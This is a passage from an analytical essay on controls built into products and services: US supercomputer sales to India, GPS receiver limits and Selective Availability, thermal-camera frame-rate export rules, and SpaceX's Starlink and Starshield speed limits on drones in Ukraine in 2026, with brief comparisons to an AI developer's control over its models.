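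The Delhi Cray had been far easier to watch. It was one machine in one building, and India needed Cray to keep it running. The only other country that made supercomputers had agreed to similar rules. India also hoped to buy more, so it had a reason to follow the rules, and the United States cared enough to pay for guards. None of this was true of the several hundred smaller computers sold each year through resellers who sometimes did not report the final customer.

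Like the Delhi weather centre, a classified cloud has a fixed site, a short list of users and detailed logs, but the customer, not the supplier, controls them.

### Whether the delay was worth having

Milhollin welcomed the collapse of the second Cray sale. He told Auerbach that India's need to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy", and compared the difference between the two machines to that between a pistol and an assault rifle. Other supporters of the controls told Johnston that the wait had postponed secret work on nuclear weapons. On this view, a restriction succeeds if the other side spends years and money to get something worse, even if the restriction does not last forever.

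Cray said the government had created a competitor. The company had already built the $10 million computer for Bangalore, could not find another buyer, and used its components to test spare parts. By 1993, India's PARAM had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. India could also use its own machines in its nuclear programme, or sell them to countries such as Iran, without anyone's permission.

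The nuclear laboratory's wish for a Cray in 1996 supports Milhollin's view, since it suggests that Indian weapons scientists still lacked computing they needed after years of building their own computers. But nobody has measured how much this slowed them down, and it probably mattered little for a first bomb. A US Department of Energy study, which GAO summarised, found that personal computers are adequate for simple nuclear weapons. Supercomputers help more with advanced designs, but only if the designers have good data from real explosions.

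India got that data in May 1998, when it tested nuclear devices underground. The study concluded that after the tests India might make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. American officials believed that PARAM could already reach about 2,000 MTOPS, although India would not let them test it. American companies had also sold India 19 machines above 2,000 MTOPS without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. Any delay the controls had caused was mostly over by the time the computers became most useful to India's bomb designers.

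## Limits built into GPS receivers, thermal cameras and satellite terminals

Inspectors had to visit a supercomputer to check how its owner was using it, and even then they often could not tell. For smaller goods, governments and companies have built limits into the product or the connection it depends on. These limits can make a GPS receiver stop working at missile speeds, lower a thermal camera's frame rate, or disconnect a satellite internet terminal flying on a drone.

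### The speed and altitude limits on GPS receivers

Many civilian GPS receivers stop giving a position when they are more than about 18 kilometres up and moving faster than 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometres an hour). Ballistic missiles exceed both limits, but almost nothing civilian does except space rockets and satellites.

The numbers come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that seven Western governments announced in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The United States wrote them into Category XV(c) of its Munitions List, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence for export. The regime later dropped the altitude test and raised the speed to 600 metres a second, about 1,170 knots, for receivers designed for airborne use. The Commerce Department uses the newer speed in entry 7A105 of its own control list,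 and the State Department now covers military receivers in Category XII.

These rules allow faster receivers but require a licence to export them, so manufacturers put the limit in the software of their ordinary receivers and can then sell those freely. Nobody checks the receiver after the sale. GPS satellites only transmit, so the US government cannot see who is using a receiver or switch one off.

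Some simple physics explains the choice of speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile fired at the best angle has a range of:

R = v² / g

Here v is the missile's speed when its engine stops, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. To travel 300 kilometres, the missile needs a speed of about 1,700 metres a second, more than three times the original limit, and it climbs to about 75 kilometres. An error of one metre a second in v moves the point of impact by about 350 metres. Satellite navigation could help correct such errors while the engine burns, but a receiver with the limit would stop working partway through the climb, probably before the engine cut out.

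It is hard to know how much this has hindered anyone. Designers guided ballistic missiles with gyroscopes and accelerometers for decades before GPS existed, and a government that can build the missile can probably build a receiver too. Some people have got round it. The limit probably mattered to small programmes that wanted better accuracy from commercial parts. It also inconvenienced scientists, because some manufacturers applied the two conditions separately, and their receivers stop working above 18 kilometres even on a slowly rising weather balloon.

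Drones fly far below the speed limit. Russia's BM-35 strike drone reportedly flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). That is at most 108 knots, about a ninth of the original threshold. Even a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour stays below half of it. A receiver with a limit low enough to disable a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would also stop working in a car on a motorway.

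### The blurred civilian signal

Until 2000 the United States also reduced the accuracy of every civilian GPS receiver, however fast it was moving. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the timing of the public GPS signal, while its own forces used a protected signal. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing a radio wave, which travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second. A timing error of a third of a millionth of a second therefore makes the distance wrong by 100 metres.

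Lopez reported for the aviation publisher FlightGlobal that civilian positions were accurate to about 100 metres with the errors and to 10 metres or better without them. The difference seldom mattered to a ship at sea, but it made an enemy's guided bomb likely to miss a single building. Unlike the receiver limits, the errors would have affected a slow drone flying to fixed coordinates.

The blurring made GPS less accurate for all civilian users in order to hinder a few, and President Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said civilians would be able to find locations up to ten times more accurately. The White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the number of users at more than 4 million and projected that the market would double in three years, from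 $8 billion to over $16 billion.

The blurring was also becoming less useful. The US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that removed the added errors for ships that needed an accuracy of one to three metres. The military was also developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy within one region without affecting the rest of the world. *Selective Availability*, on the government's GPS website, explains that the blurring only ever worked on the whole world at once, contrary to Lopez's understanding that the Pentagon could still bring it back regionally.

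In September 2007 the US government made the change permanent by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. Russia, China and the European Union now have their own navigation satellites, so blurring the American signal would mainly drive users to those systems. Jamming now serves the military purpose that blurring once did.

### Thermal cameras at nine frames a second

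A thermal camera forms a picture from heat, so it works in the dark. A building inspector can use one to find missing insulation and a soldier can use one to find a tank. US export rules separate the two uses partly by frame rate, the number of pictures the camera takes each second. Common uncooled cameras that take more than nine frames a second fall under 6A003, a strict entry in the Commerce Department's list. Slower ones fall under 6A993, which has much lighter controls. Until 2009, exporters generally needed a licence to send the faster cameras anywhere except Canada.

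BIS chose frame rate because it affects how well a camera follows movement. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2009) that a higher rate generally captures more detail about a moving object's path. At nine frames a second, a truck crossing the picture at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.5 metres between frames, compared with 23 centimetres at 60 frames a second. The lower rate makes the truck harder to aim at but barely affects someone inspecting a wall.

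This reasoning is weaker for drones. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 33 metres between frames at the slower rate, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only three. The drone's camera would take almost 100 pictures over the last 300 metres. That is probably enough to hit a parked truck, but not necessarily one that turns at the last moment.

In 2009 BIS also began requiring a licence for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above nine frames per second. The bureau was worried about cameras that American companies had already exported, which suggests that some of them were limited only by software. The same rule extended American export controls to foreign-made military equipment containing the faster cameras, however small the American share of the product. A European company that built such a camera into a weapon sight could therefore need American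 permission to sell it to a third country.

At the same time, the bureau dropped the general licence requirement for sales to 36 friendly countries if the camera took no more than 60 frames a second, had no more than 111,000 detector elements and would not be built into another civilian product. The element limit allows a 320 by 240 sensor, which has 76,800 elements, but not a 640 by 480 one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tightened the rules for slow thermal cameras in 2016, when it began requiring a licence for military buyers of models with nine frames per second or fewer everywhere except Canada. After Covid-19 made thermal cameras popular for fever checks, even an allied army that wanted one at the door of a building needed a licence. *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) ended the requirement for close allies. BIS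 had approved thousands of their applications over the previous decade and refused none. The requirement remains for military buyers in most other countries, and the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, still lists cameras with nine frames per second or fewer.

By then foreign production had caught up with American production and had probably overtaken it in volume. BIS acknowledged that companies abroad, including in China, were making and widely selling these cameras, and that its own tighter controls had helped hold back American exports. Chinese manufacturers accounted for half of the thermal imagers shipped worldwide in 2023, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *From Challenger to Leader*. Those sales were mostly to industry and consumers, where Chinese companies compete on volume. Western companies were still strong in defence, firefighting and security,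 so the shipment figures do not show that China makes better military cameras. More recently, the market research firm Yole Group has observed Chinese and Western suppliers separating into two industries, which would leave American rules with even less influence over Chinese cameras.

A limit of nine frames per second therefore restrains a foreign army only if it wants to use American cameras. The Institute for the Study of War assessed that Russia probably began using Shahed-type drones with thermal imagers in June 2025. It did not identify the imagers' manufacturer or frame rate.

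### SpaceX's limits on Ukrainian drones

SpaceX has much more control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, than a manufacturer has over the GPS receivers or cameras it sells. Each Starlink terminal sends as well as receives, so SpaceX can tell which account it belongs to, where it is and how fast it is moving. The company can disconnect one terminal, or every terminal in an area, while they are in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has much the same power over its customers' accounts.

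SpaceX gave Ukraine thousands of Starlink terminals after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the army built its communications around them. The company was less willing to see them used in attacks, and in February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. It released no figures on how many drones this affected. SpaceX also blocks service by location, known as geofencing, according to *Russian drones use Starlink*. A Ukrainian drone loses its connection when it crosses into Russia because SpaceX does not offer service there.

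Accounts differ on the best-known case, a planned attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet in 2022. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) reports that Elon Musk ordered SpaceX to disable coverage in Crimea to prevent the attack. Musk has said that the company had never switched on coverage there, and that he refused an urgent Ukrainian request to do so. In both versions, Musk decided whether the attackers could use Starlink.

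The restrictions were far from complete. Meduza also reports that from 2023 Ukraine had a system for controlling long-range air and sea drones through Starlink. But Ukrainian troops reportedly lost their connection again in 2024 when they advanced into Russia's Kursk region.

### The cut-off of Russian terminals in February 2026

Russian troops also used Starlink, on terminals that smugglers had brought in since 2023. They used the terminals mostly to send live drone video to commanders, who directed small assault groups by radio or text message. Ukraine tolerated this for a long time because many of its own terminals were unregistered too. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, warned that cutting off the service near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations.

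Ukraine changed its mind when Russia put the terminals on large numbers of drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, cheap Molniya drones normally reach about 30 kilometres, but with Starlink they helped Russia attack vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front in January 2026. An operator could watch the video from far away and steer the drone into a moving truck, and ordinary jamming had little effect. On 26 January, Russia attacked Kyiv with BM-35 drones carrying the terminals.

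On 1 February SpaceX imposed a speed limit on its satellite terminals at Ukraine's request. Meduza reports that a terminal restarts after two minutes above 90 kilometres an hour, while The Record, citing a Ukrainian military outlet, gives a preliminary limit of about 75. Either limit would interrupt a strike drone's connection, although a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour could travel five kilometres in the two minutes before the restart. A terminal on an express train would also restart, because the limit uses only speed to identify weapons.

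A speed limit also doesn't stop troops from using a terminal in a trench or a command post, so on 2 February the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution allowing only registered terminals to work in the country. *Countering russian drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, calls the list of approved terminals a "whitelist". People with one terminal could register it online, but those with several had to go to a government office, which made it harder for a collaborator to register terminals for the Russian army. Military units had a separate, secure channel. On 4 February Russian military bloggers reported that front-line troops had lost their connections, and the next day Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that the first group of approved military terminals was working.

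The reported effects were quick. A Ukrainian brigade spokesperson in the Zaporizhia area described fewer Russian assaults and drone flights. On 17 February a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces reported fewer attacks by FPV drones but more by glide bombs. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that Rubikon, a leading Russian drone unit, had stopped giving locations for its strikes. That is weak evidence, since the unit may have had other reasons to hide where it operates. Nobody published a count of long-range strikes before and after the cut-off, and the brigade and the southern command both had an interest in reporting success. Still, a sudden loss of live video would plausibly hurt an army that relied on it.

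Russia kept attacking by other means, including drones that pass signals to one another. The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. If that was right, the cut-off left Russia without one for roughly the spring and early summer of 2026.

The problems for Ukraine were mostly administrative. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* reports that Ukraine uses about 30,000 Starlink systems. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of them with their own money, and some feared that registration was a first step towards confiscation. Other soldiers complained that newly registered terminals would not reconnect. These problems were less severe than the catastrophe Fedorov had predicted two years earlier, probably because Ukraine and SpaceX sorted terminals one by one instead of cutting off service to the whole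 front.

### The limits on Ukraine in October 2026

Eight months later, Ukraine's own drones lost their connections to Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments, which runs over the Starlink satellites. On 14 October the Ukrainian command reported that terminals were disconnecting above 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

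Several Ukrainian operations failed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the limits complicated strikes in occupied territory and hampered the interceptor drones that shoot down Shaheds. A Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that must stay below 160 to keep its link cannot catch one from behind. This limit resembled the one Ukraine had requested against Russian attackers.

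The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, but did not say who gave it. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Musk wrote that the military and ultimately the president decided on any limits, and that Starshield systems were "owned and controlled by the US government" (AFP, *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system*, 2026).

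Other people familiar with the matter told CBS News that Musk had decided on the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). Arhirova (2026), in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*, reported that Trump denied responsibility and doubted that Musk was responsible, while members of his cabinet gave mixed accounts. The two versions might both be true if somebody in the White House asked for a limit and Musk agreed to it, but no public document confirms this.

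The first restriction lasted ten days. Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that a cap of 161 kilometres an hour (100 miles an hour) was back by 12 November, nearly three weeks after Ukraine had regained full speed. Bellini (2026) writes in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that US senators were demanding to know who had ordered it.

### Whether one company should have this power

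A provider that can disconnect an army's drones can decide which operations the army carries out. Schifrin and Nawaz (2026) discussed this power on American public television after the October restrictions, in *How Elon Musk gained so much power over U.S. security interests*. The objection to it is that voters did not choose Musk, and that a commander cannot plan an attack if a company may change the rules halfway through. Emil Michael made much the same complaint about Anthropic when he objected to having to call the company for an exception during an operation.

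SpaceX can reasonably argue, at least for its civilian service, that a company offering internet access has not agreed to guide explosive boats into a harbour and may refuse to do so, especially if it fears that the attack will widen the war. Its ability to refuse also allowed it to help Ukraine in February 2026. Taking this power away from SpaceX would not remove it, since a government that ran the network could use it for its own purposes, as happened in October if the officials who spoke to Reuters were right.

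The February measures were easier to defend because people could see who was responsible. The Ukrainian government requested them, adopted a public resolution and explained how to register. In October, users learned of the limit when their drones disconnected, and no one admitted ordering it. A published procedure would have given Ukraine someone to appeal to, though it would not have settled whether the limit was right.

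Government ownership did not make responsibility clearer. Anthropic could not switch off Claude in a classified cloud because the department and its contractors controlled access. Starshield's formal arrangement sounds similar, but reports disagree about whether SpaceX's owner could restrict it by himself. Responsibility depends on who can operate the controls in practice as well as who owns the system.

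### Fixed limits and live connections

The table compares what each method could distinguish and who could adjust it.

| Limit | What it can distinguish | Who can change it after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver cut-off | Speed and altitude | Normally nobody |
| Blurred GPS signal | Military receivers from civilian ones | The US government, for the whole world at once |
| Camera frame rate | Nothing about the user or the target | Normally nobody |
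| Starlink terminal | Account, location and speed | SpaceX, within days or less |

A fixed limit works best when some physical quantity separates the weapon from nearly everything else. Ballistic missiles are much faster than most things that carry a GPS receiver, so the receiver limit has bothered few people apart from balloonists and could stay in place for decades. Frame rate is a weaker dividing line for thermal cameras, because many civilian users also want a smoother picture and will buy it from another country. Speed hardly distinguishes drones at all, so a limit may keep working as designed while armies turn to weapons it was never meant to stop.

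SpaceX could respond to a new weapon within weeks because it could still reach the terminals. It could also base restrictions on both speed and identity, which no camera or GPS receiver can do. But it has power only over people who need Starlink, and each restriction gives them a reason to reduce their dependence on it. After the October cut-off, Meduza advised Ukrainian commanders to look for a replacement, as Russian forces had started to do in February. Neither side had an equally good one available, so SpaceX's control will probably last until somebody builds a comparable network.

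That control also ends shortly before impact if the drone has onboard guidance, because disconnecting the terminal then no longer stops the attack.
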